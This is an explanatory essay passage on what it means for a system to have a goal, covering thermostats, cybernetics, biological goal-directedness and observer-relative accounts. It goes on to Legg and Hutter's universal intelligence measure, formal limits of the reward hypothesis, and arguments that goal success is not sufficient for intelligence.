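# Goal pursuit, intelligence and mind, and how humans come to have goals

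## What a goal is and when a system has one

A goal is a future outcome that an agent represents and that guides its behaviour towards that outcome over time. Psychologists study goals to explain why people persist with some tasks and drop others. Biologists use the word for migration and tissue repair, and engineers use it when they specify what a machine should do. Some accounts of intelligence and mind also rely on the concept. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and Richard Sutton ranked this among the best definitions available in *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016). Sutton works on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from numerical rewards. In an earlier essay, he also endorsed the psychologist William James's 1890 claim that the mark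 of mind is the pursuit of fixed ends by varying means.

These claims raise four questions. Is achieving goals enough for intelligence? Does reaching a goal show that someone did something useful? Does all mental life serve goals? And where do human goals come from? The answers depend on what it takes to have a goal, and researchers disagree about whether thermostats, salmon and single cells have goals.

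### Goals and their neighbours

A woman is training for the Boston Marathon, and her goal is to finish the race. She represents a state of affairs that does not yet exist, and for months that representation shapes what she eats, when she sleeps and how far she runs. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) also uses this example.

A desire inclines someone towards an outcome but need not lead to any action. The runner may have wanted to run Boston for ten years without running a mile. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, distinguish goals from hunger in much the same way. Hunger can lead someone to select the goal of eating, but people also ignore hunger while they finish something else. On their account, a goal drives behaviour towards a specific end state that the person could perceive, and hunger alone does not. They also warn that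 if everything that drives behaviour counts as a goal, "behaviour serves goals" becomes true by definition.

An intention is a settled commitment to act that guides later planning and is not easily reconsidered. Once the runner has decided to enter the marathon, she arranges her holidays around her long runs and does not reconsider racing because of one wet day. In philosophy, an *end* is whatever someone does an action for. If she runs the marathon to get fit, fitness is a further end; if she wants to finish a marathon for its own sake, finishing is a final end. Instrumental rationality is the choice of effective means to the ends one already has. Choosing a sensible training plan is instrumentally rational whether or not the marathon is worth running.

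The function of a trait or process is what natural selection favoured it for, or what it contributes, whether or not anyone aims at it. The runner's sweat cools her, and she need not know that it does. A stag's antlers likewise have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what the antlers' goal is, as Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out. Okasha, a philosopher of biology, also discusses a case in which one behaviour seems to have a goal and a different function. Some freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of each day. Experiments with artificial light show that the movement responds to light, so the philosopher Larry Wright called constant light the goal. But the movement probably evolved because it helps plankton avoid predators, and light happens to vary with that danger. (*Goal* here has a wider sense than the runner's, since nobody supposes that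 plankton picture a level of brightness.)

A habit is behaviour that a situation triggers and that continues even when its outcome is no longer wanted. The week after the race, the runner may have her shoes on at six in the morning before she remembers that she meant to rest. Psychologists test for habits by making the outcome unwanted and checking whether the behaviour stops, a procedure called outcome devaluation.

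In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the learner receives for each experience and whose long-run total it tries to raise. A designer can use reward to specify a goal, but the learner can easily earn reward without achieving that goal. Suppose a designer wants a simulated runner to get faster, and adds one point for every minute by which today's time beats yesterday's. The learner can then collect unlimited points by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. To prevent this, the designer must also subtract a point for every minute lost. Abel and Ho use a version of this case to explain a result that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 about how to add bonuses without changing which behaviour is best for the original goal. In the simplest case, where later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* has to equal Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),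 where Φ is a fixed score for each state. These bonuses add up to zero around any loop that returns to its starting point, so the learner gains nothing by repeating the loop.

Sutton holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this "reward hypothesis" among the implicit assumptions that the field should relax. There are also formal proofs that some kinds of reward cannot express certain goals.

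### Control and combination

Abel and Ho identify two properties that most formal accounts of goals try to capture. The first is that goals control rational behaviour. The goal of running the Boston Marathon leads a runner towards actions that make finishing more likely, such as following a training plan, and away from those that make it less likely, such as skipping practice. This distinguishes goals from desires, which may not affect behaviour at all, and from habits, which may not be rational. A goal can also override a habit, as when the runner walks past the bakery where she usually stops.

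Goals are also compositional, meaning they combine systematically with other representations. The goal of running Boston combines with the goal of avoiding injury to form a new goal, running Boston without getting injured. The runner still practises, but she lengthens her runs more gradually. Goals combine with knowledge too. If she learns that regular stretching prevents injury, she adds it to her routine, although nobody has rewarded her for stretching and her goal has not changed.

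Abel and Ho use an imaginary rat to show that combining two goals is different from combining the behaviours that serve them. In one case, the rat's goal is to reach a big yellow cheese and a small blue one (goal A). In another, its goal is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one (goal B). Each goal has a best policy, where a policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. What should the rat do if it wants all three cheeses?

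Suppose the rat starts at (0, 0), with the big cheese at (0, 10), the blue cheese at (−3, 5) and the pink cheese at (3, 5). The best route for A bends left through the blue cheese, and the best route for B bends right through the pink one. Halfway up, the average of the two routes is at (0, 5), so a rat that follows this average walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. A rat that combined the goals before working out a route would go to one small cheese, then the other, then the big one. Its route would be about 17.7 units long instead of 10, but it would collect all three cheeses. In Abel and Ho's notation, π\*<sub>A</sub> ⊕ π\*<sub>B</sub> ≠ π\*<sub>A⊕B</sub>, which means that combining the best policies for each goal does not give the best policy for the combined goals.

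The rat example is a geometric argument, so it isn't evidence about what real rats represent. It does show that a set of well-adapted behaviours cannot replace the goals behind them. To cope with new combinations of goals, an agent needs some representation of the outcomes themselves, separate from its routines for reaching them. Abel and Ho say they do not offer their two properties as necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal, which leaves open whether much simpler systems have goals.

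### The thermostat

The usual test case is the thermostat. In the old-fashioned kind that Sutton describes, the air temperature bends a piece of metal, the metal tips some mercury, and the mercury turns on the furnace. Suppose someone sets the dial to 20°C and the room cools to 18°C. The error, or the difference between the setting and the actual temperature, is now two degrees. The metal bends and the furnace lights. As the room warms, the error shrinks and the metal bends back, until near 20°C the mercury breaks the circuit and the furnace goes out. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the cycle starts again.

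This is feedback because the device's output (heat) returns to it as input (temperature). It is negative feedback because the heat reduces the error that switched the furnace on. If the switch were wired backwards, so that a warm room turned the furnace on, the feedback would be positive, because excess heat would produce more heat.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) bases its account of purpose on loops of this kind. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The paper became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

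Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. They deny that all machines behave purposefully. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's movement is not directed towards a final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does qualify, because the purpose is intrinsic to how it works. Signals from the target correct its course whenever it is off. Some behaviour corrected in this way is also predictive. For example, a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

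The analogy between animals and machines has some empirical content, because purposeful movement can fail in similar ways in both. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot further the other way, swinging more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, do something very similar. They show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouths, the hand oscillates more and more as it gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Describing such movement in terms of error and correction therefore also suggested how it would break down.

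The paper is less clear about what makes behaviour purposeful. Its definition refers to how an observer "may" interpret the behaviour, but it soon adds that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact": someone who decides to drink selects a purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions. Later accounts have tended to take up one of these two views.

### Error correction

On the cybernetic account, a system has a goal if it corrects its own errors relative to some end state. The neurophysiologist McCulloch recalled that Wiener's circle had applied feedback to goal-directed activity "from steam engines to human societies". Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, later named two features of such systems. Plasticity means that the system can reach its end state by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means that it adjusts internally to stay on course when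 something disturbs it. His standard example is the human body, which keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent.

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has extended this way of thinking to cells and tissues. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) sets out a framework for comparing very different bodies and minds. A separate review with the same main title applies it to the "collective intelligence of cells navigating anatomical space". Anatomical space is the range of shapes a body could take, and groups of cells can reach a normal shape even in novel circumstances. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis Ciure and Levin, 2025) adds that a wide variety of systems without brains learn and make decisions. The argument for talking this way is largely practical. Biologists have a reason to keep treating tissue as a problem-solver if doing so leads to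 new experiments on birth defects or cancer.

Behaviour alone does not settle whether a system has a goal, or which goal it has. Okasha discusses several difficult cases. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, which looks like plasticity, but few people would say the marble has a goal. Nagel added a condition to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law, but Okasha finds it somewhat obscure. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even after the stream has dried up. No signal can then come from the stream, so having the goal cannot consist in receiving feedback from it. The same behaviour also usually fits several end states. For example, a thermostat could be regulating the temperature of the room, or only the curvature of its own metal strip.

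Okasha thinks the best available way to fix the cybernetic account is to say that a system has a goal if some inner state represents the end state and helps to cause the behaviour. The system might, for instance, compare that inner state with its actual condition and act on the difference. The representation need not be conscious. On this view the salmon has a goal even if its stream no longer exists, because it can still represent the stream, while the marble has no goal because it represents nothing. But this narrows the cybernetic account considerably. A tadpole's tissues would have the goal of building a frog only if something in the tadpole, presumably its genome, represented the frog, and that is much more controversial than saying that a brain represents the world.

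### Usefulness to an observer

Perhaps a goal belongs to an observer's way of understanding a system rather than to the system itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several stances one can take towards a thing. In the physical stance, one predicts its behaviour from its physical properties. In the design stance, one relies on how it is built to work, and in the intentional stance, one treats it as having beliefs and desires. For Dennett, the only question about the intentional stance is whether it is useful. Sutton uses this idea to complete McCarthy's definition of intelligence, saying that a system achieves goals when someone can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A thermostat has a goal for a home-owner, who understands it as keeping the house warm, but not for a repairman, who needs to know about the metal and the mercury. Similarly,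 a weak player does best to assume that a chess computer is trying to checkmate him, while the programmer may be able to beat it by knowing how it picks its moves.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that each of four conditions for agency depends on a choice that the system itself does not determine. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed the conditions in 2009: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals or norms, and it adapts its behaviour in light of them. When a person feels their way with a stick, we can draw the agent's boundary to include the stick or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables we include in the causal model. A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change of the rule counts.

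Of Abel and colleagues' arguments, the one about goals is the most damaging to any purely behavioural test. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20°" fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. A rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer a reward function from behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. If a function gives zero reward for everything, every action is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Something beyond the behaviour must therefore rule out such answers. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave the formal proof to later work.

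A critic can reply that this confuses how people detect goals with what goals are. Okasha makes that complaint about one of Nagel's arguments, and it has more force here. If a neuroscientist could predict the marathon runner perfectly from her neurons, the runner would still have her goal. A description can also be tempting without being true. A report for the John Templeton Foundation (2023) discusses a film of an immune cell pursuing a bacterium. The cell is presumably following a chemical trail, but it is almost impossible to watch the film without seeing a predator and its prey. A stronger example is the *Portia* spider, which makes long detours to reach its prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seems to study the terrain before it sets off. Describing the spider as planning its route would have hidden the correct explanation, which experiments show is a simple rule about horizontal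 lines in its field of view.

Defenders of the observer-relative account can reply to the spider case that usefulness is not a matter of taste. Talk of goals does not improve anyone's predictions about a rock, and once the experimenters changed what the spider saw, the rule predicted its behaviour better than talk of planning did. Okasha himself allows that there may be no sharp line between real and as-if goals, but adds that there can still be clear cases of each. The defenders' reply does not explain why talk of goals works so well for the runner. The obvious explanation is that she represents the race, which is a fact about her and not about the observer.

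### Systems that keep themselves going

Enactive and organismic accounts raise a different objection, that nothing is at stake for a thermostat. If the room drops to 5°C, the homeowner shivers but the thermostat is not harmed. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, traces the difference to self-maintenance. An organism is autopoietic, meaning that its main product is itself. Things matter to it because it depends on an environment that may not provide what it needs. A tool has no such stake, and any intelligence it shows derives from the people who design or use it. On this view, only living things, or machines organised like them, have goals of their own. Bruiger allows that a machine could conceivably have goals related to its own well-being, but doubts that building one would be easy or wise.

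Many human goals are hard to explain by self-maintenance. Running a marathon does little to keep a body alive and can harm it, and people on hunger strike pursue a goal at the expense of their survival. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama locate norms in the organisation of behaviour itself, rather than in survival or evolutionary selection. They describe this organisation as a "heterarchy" (a network without a single commanding level) of goals and patterns of sensing and moving, and purposive behaviour as the management of tensions within it. Their main example is the A-not-B error, in which infants who have repeatedly found a toy at place A keep reaching for A after watching someone hide it at place B. Barandiaran and Rama treat the error as a breakdown of coordination within this network, and so as a sign that the infant's behaviour has norms it can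 fail to meet.

That makes room for the marathon, but if goals can arise from the organisation of behaviour and need not serve life, it is less obvious why only a living thing could have them. The organismic account is strongest on whose goal it is and for whom success matters. A chess program may contain an explicit description of checkmate and search for moves that lead there, while nothing good or bad happens to it whether it wins or loses. It seems better to say that the program has a goal but no stake in it than to say that it has no goal.

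### The meaning of "goal" from here on

From here on, *goal* means a represented future outcome that guides sustained behaviour towards it. The definition takes the inner representation from the repaired cybernetic account. It includes human goals that nobody has put into words, which O'Reilly and colleagues suspect are the more common kind. It does not require life, consciousness or a stake in the result. A biologist or engineer who counts any error-correcting system as goal-directed is using the word more broadly.

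The thermostat is a borderline case. Its dial setting represents a temperature and helps cause the furnace to light, but the thermostat cannot combine that setting with other information. If the owner leaves for a month with the windows open, it keeps the furnace running until the tank is empty, because neither the owner's absence nor the price of oil can affect what it does. The runner who learns in March that she has a stress fracture can combine the same goal with this new fact and spend April training in a swimming pool.

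## Intelligence measured by goals achieved

McCarthy's definition covers only "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. The marathon runner needs strong legs as well as a training plan, but presumably only her planning counts towards her intelligence. McCarthy added that "varying kinds and degrees of intelligence occur in people, many animals and some machines". To compare those degrees, someone has to decide which goals count and how to add up success at different ones. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter attempted this in 2007.

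### From 70 definitions to one

Legg and Hutter started by collecting other people's definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists about 70, including McCarthy's. Half come from psychologists, and the rest from AI researchers, dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems.

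Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual who interacts with an environment, it involves success at some objective, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different objectives and environments. They combined these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Many of the definitions mention learning, reasoning or knowledge instead of goals. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) treat these as capacities that help an agent succeed, and define intelligence by that success. They object that Terman's definition only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking, and that under a definition based on knowledge, a library might count as intelligent. They also leave out efficiency, which some AI researchers include. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve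 problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

Legg and Hutter's definition is an interpretation of the list, not a summary of what everyone on it believed. One psychologist wrote of the capacity "to profit by experience", which suggests an objective. Another listed sensation, perception, memory, imagination and several other faculties, without mentioning an objective. Legg and Hutter say it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

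### The universal intelligence measure

To express the sentence mathematically, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, each guess is an action, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds and one head in 32 per cent, so a player who learns from the results will switch to guessing two.

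They chose reward because many agents cannot follow instructions. Nobody can explain a trick to a dog, but a trainer can give it treats. In this framework an agent's goal is always to collect reward, while the environment determines whether reward comes from winning a game or solving a puzzle. (This is a wider sense of *goal* than a represented future outcome, since a very simple learner could collect reward without representing anything it was trying to bring about.)

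The measure adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V(π, μ)

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent's policy, which takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, which takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible observation and reward.
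- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The symbol Σ means that we add the terms for all of them.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect to collect in environment μ, averaged over chance.

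The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with each extra bit in an environment's description, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits what we have seen. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 for the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in environments with short descriptions. How simple an environment is to describe differs from how easy it is to succeed in. For example, an elaborate world that gives full reward whatever the agent does has a long description, but any agent can succeed in it.

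Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward is limited from the start, so they don't have to choose how much to weigh early rewards against later ones. That choice can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 points to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Researchers usually handle this by shrinking later rewards by a fixed factor per round. With a factor of 0.95, an agent hardly plans more than 20 rounds ahead, and any other factor also sets some horizon. Under Legg and Hutter's limit, each environment instead has its own balance between early and late rewards.

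Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments, with descriptions 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist gets a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the other two, so its weighted sum is 0.5. A generalist gets 0.6 in each, so its weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525. The generalist scores slightly higher, although the specialist does much better in the environment with the most weight.

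Real specialists usually score lower than this one, because the environments they excel in are complicated and so have little weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would earn nearly all its score from chess and fail at trivial tasks elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which actions have brought rewards after each observation, picks the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. They expect the learner's score to rise if it also takes account of its previous action, and again if it plans two steps ahead. They illustrate the benefit of planning with a playground slide. Sitting at the bottom gives a small reward and climbing gives none, but sliding down afterwards gives 16 times as much as sitting. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb. Legg and Hutter say that without experiments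 it is hard to know how people would score, and that some learning algorithms might not be far behind them.

### Dependence on the description language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Formally, K is defined relative to a particular universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. On a different machine, the same three environments might have descriptions 1, 3 and 4 bits long, giving them weights of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.0625. The specialist would still score 0.5, but the generalist would score only 0.6 × 0.6875 = 0.4125. The ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed. The specialist's share of the available points rises from 57 to 73 per cent while the generalist's stays at 60, so the reversal is not merely due to there being fewer points available.

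The choice of language can matter a great deal in Υ, because description lengths are exponents there. If a switch adds 20 bits to one environment's description and none to another's, the first environment's relative weight falls by a factor of about a million. For many other purposes the choice hardly matters. A program for one universal machine will run on another if we put a translator in front of it, so switching machines lengthens any description by at most the length of the translator, and a few extra bits make little difference when we measure the complexity of a very long string.

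In 2007, Legg and Hutter accepted that a different reference machine could rank agents differently, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect could be. It examines AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Υ for a given language. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

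Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. We can choose a new language that puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on one environment, which gives full reward forever to any agent that starts by going right and nothing to any that starts by going left. The old AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is a language in which it scores as close to the maximum as we like.

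A bad language can also make AIXI perform badly, since AIXI uses the same weights to predict its environment. If nearly all the weight falls on an environment that forever punishes any departure from a certain policy, AIXI will stick to that policy as long as the policy yields some reward, and so will never find out that the punishment isn't real. When predicting a string of ones and zeros, it could keep following a policy that is right a third of the time, even though random guessing would be right half the time.

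A defender can reply that nobody would choose such strange languages, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. But it is hard to say which languages are natural. We could require a short translator to some standard language, but then which languages count as natural depends on the standard. An earlier attempt to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another failed because the equations it relied on had no solution. People could still agree on a language and compare agents in it, but their choice would not follow from the mathematics.

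Even in an agreed language, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. To confirm that a program is the shortest description of something, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may still be running, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although nobody can check for all of them.

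There are computable substitutes that take a program's running time into account as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo used one to grade the puzzles in his C-Test. The puzzle "a, d, g, j" (answer *m*) has complexity 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (answer *g*, because two series alternate) has complexity 12. People have taken this test with plausible results. Legg and Hutter mainly criticize it for being passive, because the test-taker predicts a series but never has to act on an environment that responds.

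### Goals written as reward

Υ also represents goals using reward. The general form of this assumption is Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal can be treated as maximising a single number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that if we accept both this hypothesis and McCarthy's definition, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

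In 2021 David Silver and colleagues proposed a related hypothesis, "reward is enough", according to which intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This could be false even if reward can express every goal, because an agent might earn plenty of reward without developing those abilities. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) left for future work the question of whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour. Their results instead challenge the reward hypothesis.

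They studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience. They proved that a designer who divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones cannot always find a Markov reward that makes all the acceptable policies best and all the others worse. For some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no such reward exists.

In one of their examples, with rooms and buttons added, a robot moves back and forth between two rooms and presses either a red or a green button in each. The designer wants it to press different colours in the two rooms, but doesn't mind which colour it presses in which room. Suppose some Markov reward makes both acceptable policies (red–green and green–red) best, so that each earns *M* per round trip. Together they use each of the four buttons once, so the four button rewards add up to 2*M*. The unacceptable policies, red–red and green–green,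 also use each button once between them, so their earnings add up to 2*M* too. Since no policy can earn more than *M*, each of these must earn exactly *M*, and the robot has no reason to avoid them.

If two policies are best under a Markov reward, any mixture of their actions is also best. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses this to show that no Markov reward can express the goal "always go in the same direction". A Markov reward also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, because if that mixture is best, so is playing rock every time.

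These failures also occur when the sets of acceptable policies are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues generated such sets in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every condition some sets fitted no Markov reward. The proportion that did fit fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But nobody is likely to have a random set of policies as a goal, so the experiment does not measure how often designers would run into the problem. Some environments also avoid the problem entirely, so Abel and Ho's informal version of the theorem, that every finite environment has an inexpressible set, is too strong. If an environment has one state and two actions, a reward can favour either action or treat both alike, which covers every possible set of acceptable policies.

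We can solve the robot's problem by giving it a memory. If its current state includes the last button it pressed, the designer can reward it for changing colour. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel's group resolved the example this way. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) instead replaces the single reward number with several. The robot example does not count against Υ, because Υ's environments can already base rewards on the whole history.

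### The conditions for a reward to exist

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They proved that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
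2. Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience *t* in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(*t*), a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on *t*.

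John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that the first four conditions are enough to give every history a numerical value, or utility. We could then define the reward for each new experience as how much it raises total utility, but that reward might depend on everything that happened before. With the fifth condition, the value of a history that starts with experience *t* and continues with *h* is *u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)·*u*(*h*), where the reward *r*(*t*) depends on *t* alone. The robot's task breaks the fifth condition because pressing green is better than pressing red after red, but worse after green. The formula can't represent this, since multiplying by γ(*t*), a number between 0 and 1, can shrink the difference in value between two continuations but can't reverse it.

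Other goals violate the earlier conditions, and these do matter for Υ. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest expected fares, provided that its batteries don't lose charge on average. Plan A earns 1 and leaves the charge unchanged, plan B earns 3 but loses a unit of charge, and plan C earns nothing but gains a unit. The company prefers A to B because B loses charge. Now suppose it must choose between a coin toss between A and C and a coin toss between B and C. The first earns 0.5 on average. The second earns 1.5 and doesn't lose charge on average, so the company prefers it, which violates independence. Wanting to mix rock, paper and scissors evenly for its own sake also violates independence.

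Bowling and colleagues respond that goals with limits of this kind do not always fit their notion of a goal. That protects the theorem, but the company's aim looks like an ordinary goal. The more natural conclusion is that the reward hypothesis holds for goals that meet the five conditions, and that people have some goals that don't. People also often choose inconsistently, but this is less damaging to the hypothesis because, as Bowling and colleagues say, someone's goal is separate from how they behave in pursuing it.

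The theorem also does not determine the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the preferences the same. This is harmless when an agent has one goal, but Υ adds up rewards from different environments, and an agent's preferences within chess and within draughts do not determine how much a win at one should count relative to a win at the other. Even when a suitable reward exists, designers may write one that fails to capture what they wanted.

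### The appeal of the definition

Despite these problems, the definition has advantages over its rivals, most obviously its generality. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it makes little sense for a fly or a chess program. Measures that suit animals give odd results. Legg and Hutter remark that if we judged intelligence by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Υ applies to anything that can act and receive reward, without assuming human senses, language or culture.

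An agent also needs breadth to score highly. When Legg and Hutter wrote, programs could already identify patterns in shapes, predict number sequences and solve verbal analogies. Someone could combine such programs into a machine that earned a respectable IQ score but was nearly useless at anything else. They also observe that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

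Finally, Legg and Hutter's definition ignores how an agent works inside and considers only how well it performs in a wide range of environments. Ricardo Gudwin, who is on their list, also defines intelligence by success in many environments, but he thinks a proper test has to examine a system's architecture as well as its behaviour. Ignoring the architecture lets Legg and Hutter compare brains and machines without first settling how either of them thinks. It also means, as Leike and Hutter note, that a long enough table of AIXI's early moves would score almost as well as AIXI.

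## Success without intelligence

However well it scores, a table of AIXI's moves never works anything out, and most people would hesitate to call it intelligent. If they are right, achieving goals is not sufficient for intelligence. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If intelligence is nothing more than success at achieving goals, then anything that succeeds as well as an intelligent agent is at least as intelligent.
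2. Some things succeed as well as an intelligent agent without being intelligent.
3. Therefore intelligence is something more than success at achieving goals.

*Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, a student thesis in mathematics and philosophy by Xin Guan, argues against the view that an agent is intelligent if its performance in some set of test environments is above some threshold. Guan first argues that the threshold can't be the best performance the agent's brain or hardware allows. In Guan's example, Peter, who has never heard of Pythagoras's theorem, wants to know the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 cm and 4 cm. He draws the triangle carefully and measures 5 cm. Someone then teaches him the theorem, and the next time he gets the answer in under ten seconds. His brain has barely changed, so his first attempt was well below the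 best it could do, but drawing the triangle was still an intelligent idea.

The threshold must therefore be lower. Guan then looks for pairs in which an unintelligent agent outperforms an intelligent one, because any threshold low enough to include the intelligent agent will also include the unintelligent one.

### Luck

Guan takes one such pair from the philosopher Philipp Koralus. A man in a persistent vegetative state owns a house in an up-and-coming neighbourhood. A talented entrepreneur runs several businesses, but her net worth grows slightly more slowly than his. If success means growth in net worth, he is more successful than she is.

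One could object that the man isn't doing anything, so the success isn't his. Guan therefore replaces him with Mary, who knows nothing about property and keeps her house because she loves it. She isn't trying to make money either, so Guan changes the example again. Mary now intends to make money, but her reason for expecting to is bad. She believes that the things she loves will go up in value. She has a goal, acts on it and achieves it, but she still seems lucky rather than clever.

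In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) finds the same problem in a well-known experiment in which children can earn extra marshmallows by waiting. A child who waits gets the same number of marshmallows whether they foresaw the reward or wanted a marshmallow at once and chose to wait by mistake.

Defenders can respond by requiring more than one success. Legg and Hutter's Υ measures expected reward, so a single lucky coin toss doesn't raise it. Mary is lucky in a different way, because her rule of never selling what she loves works every time in a neighbourhood where prices keep rising. Her luck would show only in a different environment, such as a falling market, where the same rule would ruin her but the entrepreneur would probably sell. Guan accepts that looking at performance across many tasks deals with both the investor's case and Mary's. Luck is therefore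 a problem only for someone who infers intelligence from one result.

### Procedures without understanding

Students can also succeed by following a procedure blindly. Suppose a girl has learned that to divide by a fraction, you turn it upside down and multiply. She gets every question on the worksheet right, but when someone asks how many half-litre glasses she can fill from a three-litre jug, she doesn't see that this is the same kind of problem. She doesn't understand why the procedure works, so she can't tell when to use it.

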